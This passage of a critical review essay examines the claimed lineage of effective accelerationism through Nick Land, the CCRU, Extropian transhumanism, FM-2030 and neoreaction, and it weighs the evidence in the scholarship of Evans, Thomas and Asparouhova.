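The essay bases its case for kinship on likeness, which is easy to find. Another version, Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip*, also finds accelerationism in Jack Kerouac's *On the Road* and in songs by the Doors. Evans is also careless with dates. The essay says Plant founded the CCRU in 1993, two years before the date the unit itself gives. It describes Land's breakdown and then introduces "Meltdown" as his last text from the same period, though he had presented it in May 1994. A reader could easily think that the breakdown produced "Meltdown".

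"Cousin" is still a good word, for a reason Evans doesn't give. Cousins share grandparents even if they have never met, and both groups demonstrably used Moravec's work. Cybernetics may be another shared source. Evans says that the CCRU grew out of it, and Thomas, drawing on Katherine Hayles and Dan Zimmer, says much the same of transhumanism. Cyberneticians described animals, machines and companies as systems that process information. Once people thought of a mind that way, they could imagine moving it out of the body, as the Extropians hoped to do, or finding one in a market, as Land did.

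In the summary, Evans goes further and calls accelerationism "a nihilist version" of Extropianism, which implies that it derives from Extropianism. For that to be true, Land would have had to know the Extropians' work by the early 1990s, and Evans cites no evidence that Land did.

Land's accelerationism and Extropian transhumanism may have mixed long before 2022. According to e-flux's *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries*, by 2017 neoreactionary circles online, which looked to Land for philosophical depth, had worked transhumanism into their picture of life after the singularity. Someone who spent time in those circles could have absorbed both traditions without telling them apart. Thomas also points to a personal link through Patri Friedman, who sat on the board of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ and whose father, David, wrote one of the Extropians' ten recommended books. Thomas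 lists him with Yarvin, Land and the investor Peter Thiel as a developer of neoreaction. Friedman's board seat is better evidence than a similarity between ideas, but it connects transhumanism to neoreaction, and Thomas doesn't place e/acc's founders in either group.

### What scholars have studied

In an article from about 2025, Thomas traces e/acc further back in transhumanism, to the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. In a 1973 manifesto, he argued that left and right both accept the human predicament and only try to improve life within it, whereas "up-wingers" accept no part of it as permanent. FM-2030 influenced More, and Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska later used "up" for a proactionary camp and "down" for a precautionary one. Thomas places e/acc at the end of this line and calls it "pseudo-transhumanist".

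Thomas compares published texts, without using archives or interviews. Verdon's remark to Fridman that e/acc is about "up versus down" sounds like FM-2030, but it is weak evidence of influence because Ronald Reagan, whom far more people have heard of, told a television audience in 1964 that there was no left or right, only up or down. Texts are even weaker evidence of motives. Thomas attributes e/acc's dismissal of AI risk to "an emotional revulsion" at government intervention. Verdon does dislike such intervention, but he also argued that even a brilliant machine would need slow and costly experiments, and Thomas would have to answer that argument before treating it as an excuse.

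*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) applies critical discourse analysis, the study of how language supports power, to AI company executives. This approach could help explain what Andreessen gains by calling Land a saint, but it is less suited to finding out how much of Land's work he has read.

In The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova asks instead why e/acc appeared when it did, relying largely on what its founders said at the time. Early in the pandemic, Jezos and a handful of other pseudonymous users, many of them employees of large technology companies, began talking late at night on Twitter Spaces. They felt that bureaucracy was crushing talented engineers and that their employers' culture taught them to hate themselves. Jezos wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes".

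Asparouhova mentions Land only when discussing a different group of technologists. After the 2016 election, some of them blamed America's managerial class for the country's troubles, found comfort in Land and Yarvin, and started the neoreactionary movement. Her history suggests that e/acc grew out of a different discontent, though the same person could have felt both. It explains why frustrated engineers wanted a creed, but not why they used Land's phrase in it.

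Lyddon complains in *notes towards an accelerationist theology* that everything scholars write about accelerationism is out of date before it goes to press. Slow publication does less harm to research on e/acc's ancestry, because what its founders had read by July 2022 won't change. The greater danger is that the evidence will disappear, since people delete tweets and perhaps nobody recorded the late-night conversations. A historian who wanted to know whether Jezos had read "Meltdown" before he and Bayeslord wrote their footnote could ask him, then check his answer against whatever survives from that spring.
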